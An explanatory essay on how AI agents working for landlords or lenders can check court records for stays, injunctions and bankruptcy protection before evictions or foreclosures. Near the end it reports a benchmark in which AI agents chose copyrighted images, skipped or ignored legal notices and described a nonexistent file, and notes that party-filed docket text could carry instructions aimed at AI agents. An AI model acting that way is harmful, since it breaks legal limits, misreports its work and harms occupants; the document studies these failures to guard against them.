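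Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed the latest ruling against him in his deportation case. Before Congress changed the law in 1996, a petition for review stopped most deportations automatically. Under the new law, a deportation can go ahead unless the court orders a stay. A docket entry for a petition could therefore mean that a deportation was on hold in 1995 but not in 1998, and an AI agent that had learned from old cases what docket entries mean would misread the later one.

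The Court also held that deportation is not irreparable in itself, because someone who wins after leaving can come back and regain their former status. A court can likewise order the company to let the woman back in, so the company could make a similar argument about the lockout, though not about a demolition. She may still have lost much else in the meantime.

A foreclosure sale can be just as final. In *Arrow Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Justice Grodin (1985) explained that under California's older rule, an owner who appealed without a stay and won could have the court-ordered sale undone and get the land back if the lender had bought it. The state's courts had never clearly settled whether the owner could also recover land sold to a stranger. In most other states that had considered the question, a stranger who bought in good faith kept the land if no stay was in force. Some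 courts protected even buyers who knew that the owner meant to appeal.

In 1982 California's legislature went further for foreclosures in which the lender gives up any claim to the rest of the debt. Grodin read the statute as making such a sale final, whoever the buyer was, even if an appeal court later reversed the judgment. The only exception was for irregularities in the proceedings. The company in *Arrow Sand* had no stay when the lender bought its land, so on that reading a win on appeal would no longer have undone the sale.

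The legislature made sales so final because bidders had offered less for land when owners had 12 months to buy it back. A low price hurts the owner as well as the lender, because the sale money pays off the debt. Lawmakers expected an owner who appealed to protect herself by asking the trial court for a stay and giving an undertaking that covered damage to the property in the meantime. If the trial court refused, she could ask the Court of Appeal for *supersedeas*, an order that suspends a judgment during an appeal.

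An agent preparing such a sale might therefore find a pending appeal but no stay. The law would let the agent continue, but if the owner later won, she might not get her land back. That risk is a good reason to check whether she has a pending request for a stay, but a weaker reason to wait for the whole appeal. If agents across the state waited for appeals to end, they would bring back much of the uncertainty the legislature wanted to remove.

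### What a judge asks before granting an injunction

An interim injunction restrains someone until the court decides the main case. In India, a judge asks whether the applicant has a *prima facie* case (one that looks sound on an early reading), whether the applicant would suffer irreparable loss without the order, and which side the balance of convenience favours. Oka (2024), in *High Court Bar Association, Allahabad versus State of U.P. & Ors*, wrote that judges keep the same three factors in mind when they stay proceedings, even if the order does not mention them. American federal courts ask similar questions before granting a preliminary injunction and also consider the public interest.

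For the woman in the house, a handwriting expert's report on the disputed signature might supply the *prima facie* case. Losing her home would support a finding of irreparable loss, and the court would weigh that against the harm a delay would cause the company. If she gets the injunction, the agent can infer that a judge has looked at the evidence and found a *prima facie* case, but not that she will win.

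Sometimes a judge makes an order before hearing from the other side. In India this is called an *ad-interim* order, and Oka wrote that it should normally last only a limited time. The judge knows less about the dispute at that point, so the order is weaker evidence that the claim is good, but while it lasts the company must obey it as fully as any other order. An agent that scored orders by the claimant's chance of winning might discount this one and help its user disobey a court.

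### Whom an order protects and whom it binds

A court order may protect only the people who asked for it. Hindustan Times' *SC stays HC demolition order of 3 more Jamshedpur buildings* describes a High Court order of January 2026 to demolish parts of 24 buildings in India. By the time of the report, the owners of six had obtained protection from the Supreme Court, and three more were due to be heard the next day. The Supreme Court ordered the authorities to keep things as they were for "the petitioners only". An agent that searched for the original demolition order would find that the Supreme Court had stayed it, and could wrongly conclude that all 24 buildings were safe. If the agent instead checked a building whose owner had not applied, it would correctly find no protection, but that could change within days if the owner applied.

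An injunction restrains particular people. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else who acts in concert with them, if they have actual notice of the order. If a federal judge forbade the company to evict the woman, the property manager would have to obey once they learned of the injunction. It would also bind a locksmith who knew about it and changed the locks for the company. State courts have their own rules.

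The bankruptcy stay does not require such notice. A lender who has never heard of the petition still has no right to hold the sale, though ignorance may help the lender avoid damages for a wilful violation. Likewise, a sheriff who carries out an eviction after the judgment has been stayed acts without authority, even if the sheriff has not yet received the order.

The harder case is when an agent finds the injunction before anyone at the company has read it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that the law could treat an AI as "knowing" any information put into it during inference, when a trained model processes a request. Under that rule, an agent would know about an injunction once the text had reached the model, but might not know about one that a search tool had saved to a file without passing it to the model. They propose the rule to let laws that depend on knowledge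 apply to AI agents, and it does not settle what the user knows.

If the manager reads the agent's message about the injunction, the manager has actual notice, just as if a clerk had delivered it. If the agent only stores the result in a log that nobody opens, it is much less clear whether the company has notice. The law often treats an employer as knowing what a human agent learned on the job, but an AI agent is not a legal person and may not count as an agent in that sense. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a rule that a corporation has notice of what is in its own records. They use it as a comparison for information that appears often in an AI's training data, but the woman's lawyer could apply it more directly to the company's search log. The company would answer that Rule 65 requires *actual* notice and that nobody had read the entry.

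A cautious company might switch off the search if every stored result counted as notice, or keep the search but stop reading the log if unread results never counted. A developer can avoid most of these bad incentives by making the agent show the order to the manager before it takes the next step, and record when it did so. The company could then hardly claim that it did not know about the order.

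### How long an order lasts

An agent may find the right order and know whom it protects and binds, but still not know whether the order is in force. In 2018, in a corruption case called *Asian Resurfacing*, the Supreme Court of India tried to give stays of trials a fixed life. The judges were worried that stays held up trials for years, and that trial courts sometimes never restarted a case because they did not hear that the stay had ended. They directed that any stay of a civil or criminal trial would end after six months unless a judge gave reasons for extending it. The trial court could then resume without waiting to hear from the court that had granted the stay.

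This rule would have been easy for a program to apply, by adding six months to the date of the stay and looking for an extension, but even judges disagreed about how to apply it. In December 2019 a magistrate in Pune, asked to resume a trial after six months, said that a lower court could not go against a High Court stay. In October 2020 the Supreme Court held that a trial court in that position had to go ahead.

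On 29 February 2024 a five-judge bench rejected the six-month rule. Writing for the court, Oka said that automatic expiry punished people for delays they had not caused and took away their protection without a hearing. He noted that the Court had already struck down a tax law that ended stays after 365 days even if the taxpayer had not caused the delay. A stay that a High Court granted after hearing both sides now ends when the court disposes of the main case, or when a judge lifts it after hearing the parties. There may be an exception for certain orders made without notice to the other side. India's constitution provides that these lapse if that side applies to cancel them and the High Court does not decide within two weeks, but the bench left open whether that deadline is mandatory.

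The age of an Indian stay is therefore poor evidence that it has ended. According to Oka, a single bench in the larger High Courts can have more than a hundred such matters on its list for one day, and a case with a stay "has a long life". If a trial had finished because its stay lapsed under the 2018 rule, the lapse remained valid after the rule changed. The judgment does not expressly deal with stays that had passed six months while the trial was still unfinished. The 2018 rule applied to stays of trials, so an agent would have been wrong to apply it to every order against a demolition.

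Nineteen months later, the same Court ended every stay on the demolition of unauthorised buildings in Chandni Chowk, a district of Delhi. According to The Pioneer's *Stay on demolition of illegal structures in Chandni Chowk to be vacated* (2025), two judges ruled on 22 September 2025 that the stays would become ineffective from 31 December. The Delhi High Court and a municipal tribunal had granted the stays, and lawyers for the city had told the judges that there were many.

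This ruling is hard to reconcile with the 2024 judgment, in which the Court said it could not use its special powers to cancel orders that favoured people who were not before it. The two judges did give anyone affected a little over three months to apply to them, but owners could do so only if they learned about the ruling in time.

An agent would have had the same difficulty, because an owner's stay was on the docket of the tribunal or the High Court, while the order that ended it was in a different case in the Supreme Court. Unless a clerk copied the ruling across, the stay's docket could still have shown it as in force in January 2026. The tribunal had been without a presiding officer for some time, so prompt updates seem unlikely. The agent would also have had to check whether the ruling covered the stay, because the judges said they were considering only the unauthorised conversion of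 homes to other uses, and then look for any later order that restored the owner's protection.

### Order sought, granted, refused or expired

A search for the word "stay" can find a request for a stay as well as an order granting one. The U.S. Supreme Court docket *Jean Marc Nken, Petitioner v. Eric H. Holder, Jr., Attorney General* (2008) lists an application for a stay on 7 November, the government's response on 17 November, Nken's reply a day later and the Chief Justice's referral of the application to the full Court on 24 November. None of these four entries stopped the deportation, though the Court later granted the stay. An agent that treated the application as an order would have been at least 17 days early. It might still have had good reason to wait for the ruling, since the step it was helping with could have been completed before the Court decided.

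Once a judge grants the order, the agent should check its terms against the job at hand, including which act it forbids or which judgment it suspends, which property it covers, whom it protects and any conditions. If a California court makes a stay depend on an undertaking, for example, an entry marked "granted" does not show that the stay is in effect unless the owner has given the undertaking.

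A court's refusal to grant a stay leaves the user as free to act as before, but a later hearing may change that. In April 2026, according to NDTV's *No Supreme Court Relief For Gurugram Builder Floors Amid Demolition Drive*, the Supreme Court of India declined to stop demolitions in Gurugram, a city near Delhi. A lawyer for residents had asked for three days' protection. The judges told the High Court to take up the matter that same day, so an agent that stopped reading at the refusal would have missed the next hearing. An agent could also have mistaken the High Court's recent stay for protection against demolition. That stay made the owners' position worse, because it suspended a state policy that let them build four floors above a parking level. Officials began their campaign against unauthorised buildings after the court granted it.

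An expired order is the hardest to recognise, because the entry granting it stays on the docket. The order may have ended on a date the judge set, or because of a later event, such as the dismissal of a bankruptcy or a ruling in another court. If the agent can't find what ended the order, it should treat the order as still in force and ask the manager for proof that it has ended. A company with the right to evict should usually be able to get that proof from the court, but the woman may have no way to show the agent that her order is still in force before the locksmith arrives.

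## What a machine must establish before it can rely on a court record

An agent must find the right order before it can work out what the order forbids and whether it has ended. A clerk who knows the county finds the docket, recognises the names and notices when something looks odd. A developer has to enable the agent to do each of these steps and decide what happens when one fails.

### Six conditions for a checkable record

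A record is checkable if the agent can reach it, search it by parcel or person, and match the result to the right parcel or person. The record must also be current and authentic, and it must apply to the act the user requested.

An agent can't read a docket that exists only on paper in a courthouse, and it may not be able to rely on some websites either. The US Defense Department runs a free site that shows whether someone is on active military duty. D.C. Superior Court's *Instruction Sheet for Form CA 114, Servicemembers Affidavit* (2025) warns that the site was not designed for automated scripts. The department treats 1,000 queries an hour as a sign of a script, and may block an IP address whose traffic interferes with other users' access. An agent checking every tenant of a very large landlord could lose access partway through the list.

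Some records are open to an agent but can't be searched with the information it has. Brazil's land offices once recorded transactions in general books with no separate page for each property, according to *Provimento n. 217* (2026), a rule from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the country's courts and land registries. If a property is still recorded only in one of those books, an agent that knows the parcel number but not the owners' names may be unable to find the entry.

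The simplest matching error occurs when two people have the same name. If two women called Maria Santos live in the county and only one has sued over her house, the agent could stop the wrong lockout, or it could attribute the suit to the other woman and help evict the one who filed it.

A result can also be out of date. The military site shows only whether someone is on duty now, so a certificate printed in March is poor evidence about a tenant in May. An agent that reuses last month's docket search has the same problem.

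The agent also has to know that an order is genuine. If the manager pastes in an order that lifts a stay, the agent cannot tell from the wording whether a judge signed it. It should look for the same order on the court's own docket.

A genuine, current order may still not cover what the agent is asked to help with. Suppose the woman in the lockout example owns the house with her brother. The company has a judgment against both, but an appeal court has stayed it only for her. The company could still enforce the judgment against the brother, perhaps by removing him from a flat above the garage. It could not lock up the whole house, because that would put her out as well. The agent has to know whom the stay protects and which locks the locksmith will change.

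### A search with three outcomes

These conditions lead to a short procedure:

1. Write down the act, the parcel number and the name of everyone the act would affect.
2. List the records that could hold an order against the act. Search each one by parcel number and by every known version of each name.
3. Compare each result with the parcel and the people. Set aside only results that clearly concern someone or something else.
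4. Open the remaining results at their source, and read whether the order is in force and covers the act.
5. Report the outcome, with the records searched, the search terms and the time.

The outcome is "order found" if a genuine order covers the act and nothing shows that it has ended. The agent then stops and shows the order to the user. The outcome is "no order found" if every search ran properly and no remaining result could concern this property or these people. In every other case the agent cannot tell, so it pauses and lists what is missing, such as results from a court portal that did not respond or a birth date needed to tell two people apart. The same procedure works for lawsuits and notices that the rule counts as signals.

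Software often treats "no order found" and "cannot tell" as the same result, because both produce an empty screen. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 lockouts, of which judges have forbidden 30, and its search fails at random in 100 cases. About three of the forbidden lockouts will be among those 100. If the agent reports every failure as a clear search, it will book all three, and the manager will see the same message as when a search worked and found no order. Real failures are probably not random, and should be more common for people whose names clerks spell in several ways.

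Merging the two outcomes also rewards bad searches. A manager who gives the agent a tenant's nickname, or leaves out a birth date, would be cleared quickly instead of being questioned. The developer couldn't count failed searches, and so couldn't tell which courts or names were causing them. If the agent instead treated every empty result as "cannot tell", it would pause before nearly every lawful eviction, and managers would soon stop using it.

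### The military-status check before a default judgment

American courts already require a search with three possible outcomes before some evictions. When a tenant does not respond to an eviction case, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, which the court enters without hearing the tenant's side. The federal statute reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 3931. Protection of servicemembers against default judgments* says that the court must first require the plaintiff to file an affidavit stating that the defendant is in military service, that the defendant is not, or that the plaintiff cannot determine which.

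In Washington, D.C., the landlord must swear to having carefully investigated whether the tenant is in the military, and must file a separate affidavit for each defendant who has defaulted. If the tenant is in the military, or if the landlord cannot find out, the clerk's office sets a hearing and the court decides what happens next. The main virtue of this design is that uncertain cases go before a judge just as confirmed ones do.

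The quickest way to check whether a tenant is on active duty is the Defense Department's website. The landlord enters the tenant's surname with either a Social Security number or a date of birth. With a valid Social Security number, only the first three letters of the surname have to match. Without one, the whole surname must match exactly, so a landlord who misspells it could miss a tenant who is on duty. If the details fit several people on active duty, the department cannot confirm anyone's status. If the number belongs to someone on duty but the name does not fit, the department notes the mismatch on the certificate.

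These search terms suit a landlord who took an application from the tenant. The company in the lockout example claims the house under a deed and may know neither the woman's birth date nor her Social Security number. D.C. Superior Court directs people without this information to the military services themselves.

A search that finds nothing produces a certificate stating that the department "does not possess any information indicating that the individual is currently on active duty." This describes the department's data, not the tenant's status. But a landlord who attaches the certificate ticks the box for a defendant who is *not* in military service. The form therefore lets a failed match count as a finding that the tenant is not serving, even though it offers "cannot tell" as a separate answer.

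The penalty, a fine or up to a year in prison, does little to prevent this because it applies to someone who knows the affidavit is false, and a landlord who carelessly misspelt the name does not know. The landlord also has a reason not to tick "cannot determine", which leads to a hearing and probably some delay. A company whose agent pauses whenever it cannot tell will have a similar reason to avoid that answer. The developer should therefore let the search software, not the person who wants the lockout, set the outcome.

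The court also accepts an answer from the defendant, or from someone with good reason to know, if the plaintiff asks at about the time of the default and records the date. Similarly, when an agent cannot tell from several searches whether the woman has sued, it could suggest that the manager phone her and ask for a case number, which might settle the question.

### Bankruptcy matching and "the computer did it"

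The bankruptcy stay binds creditors automatically, so many of them use software to match bankruptcy notices to the accounts they are collecting. No official chooses the search terms, and a creditor usually learns that the terms were poor only when a debtor complains.

Klein (2003) called *In re Campion* "the case of the willful computer". A debt collector in Washington State received notice that Michael P. Campion of Spokane had filed for bankruptcy. Its staff put the notice in the file of Mike P. Campion of Spokane and lodged a claim in the bankruptcy for Mike's debt. Later the firm took on a second debt, in the name of Michael P. Campion. Its computer compared surnames and the first three letters of first names. "Mic" did not match "Mik", so the computer did not connect the two accounts, and the firm went after his wages.

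The military site also matches on three letters, but only when it has a Social Security number to identify the person. The collector's computer had only the letters, and it couldn't report a near match. A better program would have shown both Campions to a clerk, who would have quickly seen that they shared a surname, a middle initial and a city.

The collector argued that it did not know of the stay because it assumed that Michael and Mike were different people. Klein and two other judges rejected this. A creditor violates the stay wilfully if it knows about the stay and intends the act that violates it, even if it does not intend to break the law. The firm had already treated the two names as one person when it filed its claim, and it still counted as knowing this even if it later forgot. Klein saw no practical difference between a program that does a task badly and a clerk who does, since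 the employer bears the risk of both. Campion had put his losses at $250, but the firm also had to pay $6,735 in legal fees.

Other creditors lost cases over different system failures. Weil's *Computers Are People Too* describes how the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, tried to stop collecting from a bankrupt company called Wedco and pursue its guarantors instead, but its computer sent Wedco a collection notice anyway. Ward and Smith's *Can actions be inadvertent and intentional simultaneously?* explains that in *Defeo*, a medical business used software that kept producing invoices until staff ticked certain boxes on a patient's account. The court held that the business had acted wilfully because it had chosen to rely on the software.

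FindLaw's *In re Jennings* (2026) describes two South Carolina tenants who filed for bankruptcy on 10 March 2026. On 1 April, an employee learning their landlord's new property management software accidentally sent every tenant a notice to vacate. She told one of the bankrupt tenants to ignore it. Five days later the software sent both of them another notice, threatening eviction proceedings unless they paid within five days. The landlord blamed computer error for each notice.

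Judge Gasparini held that the violation was wilful. Once a landlord knows of a bankruptcy, she wrote, it must take the steps needed to stop its staff and computers from sending such notices. She described this as the view of most bankruptcy courts, though some have disagreed. In 1987, for example, a Missouri court held that a bank had not acted wilfully when it failed to switch off an automatic debit from a bankrupt customer's account.

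The rule was on the tenants' side in *Jennings*, but they still received no damages. They had no car and asked to attend the hearing remotely, but the judge refused because they had not filed their exhibits or a statement of the dispute on time. They did not appear, so she had no admissible evidence of any harm. By contrast, the judge in *In re Johnson*, a North Carolina case in Ward and Smith's *54,000 Reasons Not to Violate the Automatic Stay*, found 540 violations and charged the lender $100 in punitive damages for each.

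These decisions give companies little reason to hope that "the AI did it" will work better. An AI agent is less predictable than a program that compares three letters, but Klein's reasoning depended on who had put the program to work, not how it reached its result. His point about forgetting may matter more. If the company's agent finds a bankruptcy petition on Monday and tells the manager, the company knows about the stay. If a new session on Thursday has no memory of this and books the lockout, the company has forgotten in the same way as Campion's collector. An agent that checks court records should therefore save what it finds under the person and the parcel, and reread it before every later step.

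The creditors in these cases all had notice. Under the wilfulness test, a creditor without notice has no financial reason to search. The military affidavit works better here because the plaintiff has to search before the court will act.

### Brazil's national channels for court orders

Brazil assigns much of the work to its land registries. Its CNIB is a national platform for orders that freeze a person's property. The CNJ rule that founded it aimed mainly to have registry officers enter freezing orders more quickly, before the owner could dispose of the property, and to let the authorities trace someone's land anywhere in the country.

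A newer system, Constrijud, carries other court orders against land, including attachments for debt, blocks on a property's record and notices of lawsuits. CNJ's *Provimento n. 224 de 12 de maio de 2026* (2026) made it compulsory. Registry officers must check for new orders when they open, when they close and at least every two hours in between, unless their software receives orders in real time. They have ten working days to enter an order or return it with reasons. Once an order is entered, anyone who looks up the property, including a lender or an AI agent, can find it and see which court made it.

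The Brazilian rules address several of the six conditions. For matching, each property record has a 16-digit national code. If an owner divides or merges parcels, the officer must copy existing orders onto the new records and tell the court. For authenticity, a lawyer or police officer may type an order into the system, but a judge must validate it before it reaches the registry. Officers must normally return orders that arrive by any other route, but must carry them out at once if the system is down or the sender has repeatedly used the wrong route.

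The rules also require the judge to state whether the order affects the whole property or one owner's share. If the judge does not, the officer enters the order against the whole property until the court corrects it. That default protects the person who won the order at the expense of an innocent co-owner. If an order seems likely to affect someone it does not name, the officer must send it back and ask the court to clarify. This is similar to the third outcome, except that the question goes to the judge instead of the person who wants to enforce.

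An agent working for a lender may find a genuine, current court order on the right property and still have no legal reason to stop enforcement. Under one common kind of secured loan, the lender holds title until the borrower repays. If the borrower defaults, an order against the borrower's rights does not prevent the lender from taking full ownership unless a judge has expressly blocked the property's record.

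The system also has weaknesses that are evident from its own rules. Unless the law or the court grants an exemption, somebody has to pay the registry's fee before the officer makes the entry. If nobody pays, or nobody answers the officer's objections in time, the officer cancels the provisional entry. The land record may then look clear although no judge has withdrawn the order. In CNIB, when land had moved to another registry's district, the old office could not make the entry and had to forward the order to the new one. CNJ recognised that this could cause delays.

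### Whether agents look, and whether they obey

Unlike any of these systems, a language model can read a court order as well as match a name. But it can also skip the court record, or read a restriction and proceed anyway. Copyright offers indirect evidence on both risks.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 AI models on ordinary commercial jobs in which a legal limit was easy to check. The agents chose an image for a website, a piece of merchandise or a pitch to investors. They had 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, each paired with a similar-looking copyrighted photograph from a stock library. An agent could tell them apart by opening a data file with a copyright notice for each image. It was always possible to finish the job lawfully, and the agents completed more than 98 percent of the tasks.

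The researchers worded each request in four ways. The first did not mention copyright, the second reminded the agent to respect it, the third said the job was urgent, and the fourth said the job was urgent and told the agent not to worry about licences. They ran each combination 240 times and gave the same tasks to 176 people. The table shows how often three of the models and the people chose a copyrighted image, averaged over the three kinds of job.

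| | No mention of copyright | Reminder to respect it | Urgent | Told not to worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |

Half the images were copyrighted, so an agent choosing at random would break the rule about half the time. Llama-4-Scout, whose weights are public, did no better than chance when the request did not mention copyright. Claude 4.5 Opus broke the rule least often overall of the 11, but did only moderately better than chance on the same request.

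Time pressure raised violation rates for all 11 models, but usually by only two to five percentage points, and a two-point rise could easily be chance for any one model. What the user mentioned had a much larger effect. A reminder cut violations by half or more. Every company-run model tested also broke the rule less often when the user dismissed licences than when the user did not mention them. Hui and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that any talk of copyright makes these models more careful, while models with public weights tend to do as the user says.

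If that holds for property, a manager who writes "don't worry about her lawsuit" might be less dangerous than one who, like the manager in the lockout example, does not mention the lawsuit.

Hui and colleagues also examined 100 violations by three models. In about 45 percent, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25 percent, it opened the notice but chose the image anyway. Some agents assumed that the user must already have the rights because the file was in the project folder, and some lost track of the warning after looking at many other images. In about 10 percent, the agent noticed the risk but followed the user's wishes. The rest were mixed and included cases where the agent described a file that did not exist.

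A property manager's files will normally contain a deed and a judgment, so an agent that trusts its project folder could take their presence as proof that the company may evict. An agent that forgets a warning is also a risk when a docket has hundreds of entries.

The benchmark is limited evidence for a court-record check. The newest models tested date from December 2025, and later ones may do better. A copyright notice takes one step to find and a few words to read, whereas a docket requires the agent to choose a court, match a name and understand how one order affects another. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents look for a notice and comply with it, but not how often they misread dockets. The human percentages are also rough, because each rests on about 15 people if the 176 were spread evenly over the 12 combinations of job and wording.

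Instructing a model to obey the law reduces violations considerably, but they still occur in at least a tenth of cases. The most common failure was not searching the court records at all, so developers should have ordinary software start the search before every lockout, regardless of the model's assessment of the request.

### The legal interlock

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this safeguard. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each AI agent to a legally responsible person or company and govern the agent through contracts and mandates containing clauses written as code. A "legal interlock", a plug-in attached to the agent, would test each act against those clauses before the agent could carry it out.

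The interlock first confirms the agent's registered identity. It then allows the act, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person or forwards it to another control system. It records the clause, the verdict and the time so that an outsider can later rerun the decision. A machine-learning component may make the verdict stricter but may never turn a denial into permission. If a responsible person approves an escalated act, the interlock carries out only that act.

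A clause for the lockout could allow the booking only if the agent had completed a search that day and the outcome was "no order found". It would deny the booking if the outcome was "order found" and escalate it if the outcome was "cannot tell". An agent that had never searched could not book the lockout, which would deal with the most common failure in *Copyright-Bench*. But the interlock would be only as reliable as the search result. If the model confused the two Marias and reported that no order existed, the interlock would allow the lockout and record the wrong result.

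The company that deploys the agent writes the clauses, along with any other party to its contracts. The woman in the house is not a party, so nobody writes a clause on her behalf unless the company chooses to or a law requires it. The design does allow clauses that bring in statutes and court decisions. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that harm to outsiders may be left to the ordinary courts, which would hear her case after the lockout.

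Escalation can also fail, because a manager who receives dozens of questions a day may approve them without reading them. The interlock would record the manager's name with each approval, but Blycha and colleagues concede that it would not prevent careless approvals.

AULA is still an untested design. Blycha and colleagues say it prevents certain failures "by construction", but they describe these statements as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks. They are running simulations to compare agents with and without AULA, but have not reported the results.

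They do cite tests of simpler software that sits outside a model and controls what it may answer. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino built such a layer for government advice in two Australian states. It checked sources, required citations and passed risky questions to a person. It improved all four models they tested, across about 12,600 scored answers. In an earlier study of ten models, a small model with a similar layer was more accurate about when to refuse than any of the leading models without one.

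That is encouraging for the general idea, but the tests covered single questions and answers, not agents that book lockouts. In the earlier study, language models wrote and checked the test questions. The researchers also did not test what happens when a source expires, which is one of the main difficulties with court orders.

The earlier study also found that when the layer presented every source as authoritative, models became more likely to follow instructions hidden in those sources. Adding an integrity check and another required field in the model's answer removed the problem in the affected cases. Dockets carry the same risk. A court's docket is an authentic record, but the parties write most of it, and either side could file a document containing a sentence addressed to AI agents. An agent should rely on the judge's own entry for whether an order exists and what its terms are, and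 treat everything else on the docket as one side's claim.

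## Disputes that no searchable record shows

An agent can search carefully and still find no trace of a real dispute. There may be no court case, or the agent may be unable to access its record. The court's entry may be wrong or omit the outcome. The parties may have taken the dispute to a body whose decisions never appear in the local court or land records. Coverage, the share of relevant disputes that a search can find, therefore varies widely by place and type of enforcement.

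### Foreclosure without a lawsuit

In many American states, a lender can sell a borrower's home without going to court. Nolo's *How Nonjudicial Foreclosures Work* describes the usual process, called foreclosure by power of sale. The lender notifies the homeowner as state law requires and then sells the home, typically at a public auction. FindLaw counts 30 states that allow this, but its list includes Washington, D.C., and leaves out Virginia, where lenders also foreclose this way.

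The National Consumer Law Center's *Survey of State Foreclosure Laws* (2022) rates each state on whether borrowers can easily get to court before a foreclosure sale. They cannot in Alabama, where power of sale is the most common foreclosure method, because the state has no special procedure for asking a judge to review the foreclosure. A borrower who believes she has made every payment has to file her own lawsuit before the auction.

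Where lenders must sue to foreclose, a borrower can put her objection in the court record by answering the complaint. Alabama lenders can usually foreclose without suing, so an agent that finds no case there has learned very little about whether the borrower disputes the default. The first case may be the eviction after the sale, when the house already belongs to the buyer. An agent helping an Alabama lender would do better to search the lender's files for letters in which the borrower contests the debt.

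### Evictions that never reach a court

Landlords also remove tenants without a court case, which researchers call informal eviction. Some change the locks or shut off the utilities, while others threaten tenants or pay them to leave.

Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Eviction in the United States*, analysed a 2017 federal survey of households that had left a rented home in the previous two years. About 6.2 percent of those households said the move was forced. Informal evictions made up 72.3 percent of the forced moves, 5.5 times the 13.1 percent that were formal evictions, in which the landlord had filed a case.

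Gromis and Desmond advise caution about the ratio of informal to formal evictions, because the survey seems to have missed many formal ones. The survey put the formal eviction rate at 0.8 percent, while court records put it at 2.3 percent. The two rates are not quite comparable, since the survey figure is the share of recent movers displaced by a court case and the court figure is the number of eviction judgments per renting household. But the survey covered only each person's latest move, and it sampled only housing units, so it missed people who had gone from an eviction to a shelter. If the formal rate were 2.3 percent and the informal rate were correct, the ratio would be about two to one, which is what an earlier study found in Milwaukee. The survey may have missed informal evictions too. The Legal Services Corporation's *Writs of Eviction in Virginia* gives a range of two to six informal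 evictions for each formal one, which seems a fairer summary than any single figure.

The ratio of informal to formal evictions also differs between cities. In the 2017 survey it was about seven to one in the Boston area and slightly above one to one in Houston. The survey found 2.5 informal evictions per formal one in the New York area, but a separate survey of New York City found almost twice as many formal evictions as informal ones. Gromis and Desmond suggest that the city's strong tenant protections encourage people to fight in court, though the two surveys also covered different areas and periods. A docket search probably finds a much larger share of evictions in some cities than in others, but the surveys are too rough to give an agent a reliable figure for each city.

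Newer surveys use different definitions. Garrison and Shroyer's *Pressure to Move and Forced Moves Among U.S. Renter Households* uses federal data from June to August 2023 and reports that about 9.4 percent of renter households had moved in the previous six months because of some pressure to leave. This measure is very broad. The most common pressure was a rent increase, and no agent could sensibly pause at every rent increase. Fewer than 1 percent of renter households said that a landlord had changed their locks, removed their belongings or shut off their utilities. That group is closest to the lockout example, and it could still be large. Half of one percent of the country's 46 million renter households would be 230,000.

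*2025 National Renter Survey* (Abdelhadi, Pish and colleagues, 2026) found that 4.8 percent of adult renters who had moved in the past two years did so because of an eviction or to avoid one. That is roughly 1.4 million adults, but the figure combines court evictions with informal ones. In addition, 6.8 percent said one reason was that the landlord had sold the home or would no longer rent to them. Some of these moves may have been informal evictions, and others the ordinary end of a lease.

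A missing court case means something different in an eviction than in an Alabama foreclosure. American landlords generally need a court judgment to remove a tenant who refuses to leave. If the property manager asks the agent to book a locksmith for an occupied house and there is no eviction case, the lockout is probably illegal. An agent that looked only for challenges by the occupant would treat the lack of a case as permission. The agent should ask to see the judgment before booking the locksmith.

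Many informal evictions involve no lockout, so they would never trigger a search. The manager might ask the agent only to write a text message telling a tenant to be out by Friday. An agent that checks court records before booking locksmiths, but not before writing such messages, would miss the step that makes the tenant leave.

### Cases an agent cannot reach

Even when there is a case, an agent may have no way to look it up. The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC’s Eviction Project Publishes Analysis of Court Data* covers 56 places: the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and the US territories. Only 25 of them had a single free website for searching past civil cases in the courts that hear most evictions. Law360's *Eviction Case Data Often Inaccessible, Inconsistent* dates that count to September 2021 and adds that 11 others charged for the records. That leaves 20 with no website or only county-level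 data.

BRB Publications' *County and Local Courts*, an undated page advertising a paid directory, claims that 75 percent of civil and criminal courts have an online docket index. That could be right even if some states have no statewide site, because a county can run its own. But an index may show little more than the parties' names and a case number.

*Multistate Survey of Remote Public Access Models to Court Records* (Chesnais, 2026), written for Wyoming's legislature, compares Wyoming with four other states. The table shows which court records someone could get in April 2026 without going to a courthouse.

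| State | Available online | What an agent could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Supreme Court dockets, free; chancery court filings, for a fee | Every case in the district and circuit courts |
| Utah | Lower-court cases, for a fee; appeals, free | An appeal whose case number the agent does not know |
| Pennsylvania | Docket sheets and some case summaries, free | The text of most complaints and orders |
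| Minnesota | Dockets and documents, free | Street addresses; papers the parties filed before July 2015 |
| Missouri | Dockets and documents, free | Most documents filed before July 2023 |

In Wyoming, someone has to go to the courthouse and use a public terminal to see court records. In Pennsylvania, an agent might see that a judge had granted an injunction but be unable to read what it forbids. Minnesota's rules withhold street addresses from ordinary online users to protect privacy, so an agent may be unable to tell two people named Maria Santos apart. Missouri puts the parties' addresses and years of birth online, which makes matching much easier but exposes more about them.

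Starting 1 January 2027, a new Utah law will require a free website with all public court records. Users will have to register and give their identity, address and citizenship status. A property company could presumably have an employee register, but it is less clear whether the company's AI agent could use that account.

Fees also discourage thorough searches. Bellingcat's *US court case databases* lists a price of $9.99 per search in Alabama and $10 in Colorado, plus $5 to include Denver. Utah's current site charges 35 cents. If an agent searched two names before each of 1,000 lockouts, it would cost about $20,000 in Alabama and $700 in Utah. An Alabama company would have a good reason not to search for the occupant's former name or an alternative spelling, even though that search might have turned up her lawsuit.

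Some states have no central site for searching court records. Bellingcat lists California and Florida among those where users must search county by county. ThinkTennessee's *Connecting Tennessee's Courts* (2026) reports that Tennessee courts use 14 case management systems. The state's own system is the only one used in 56 counties. Another 35 counties use it alongside at least one other system, and four don't use it. An agent would have to know which system each court uses before it could call a Tennessee search complete.

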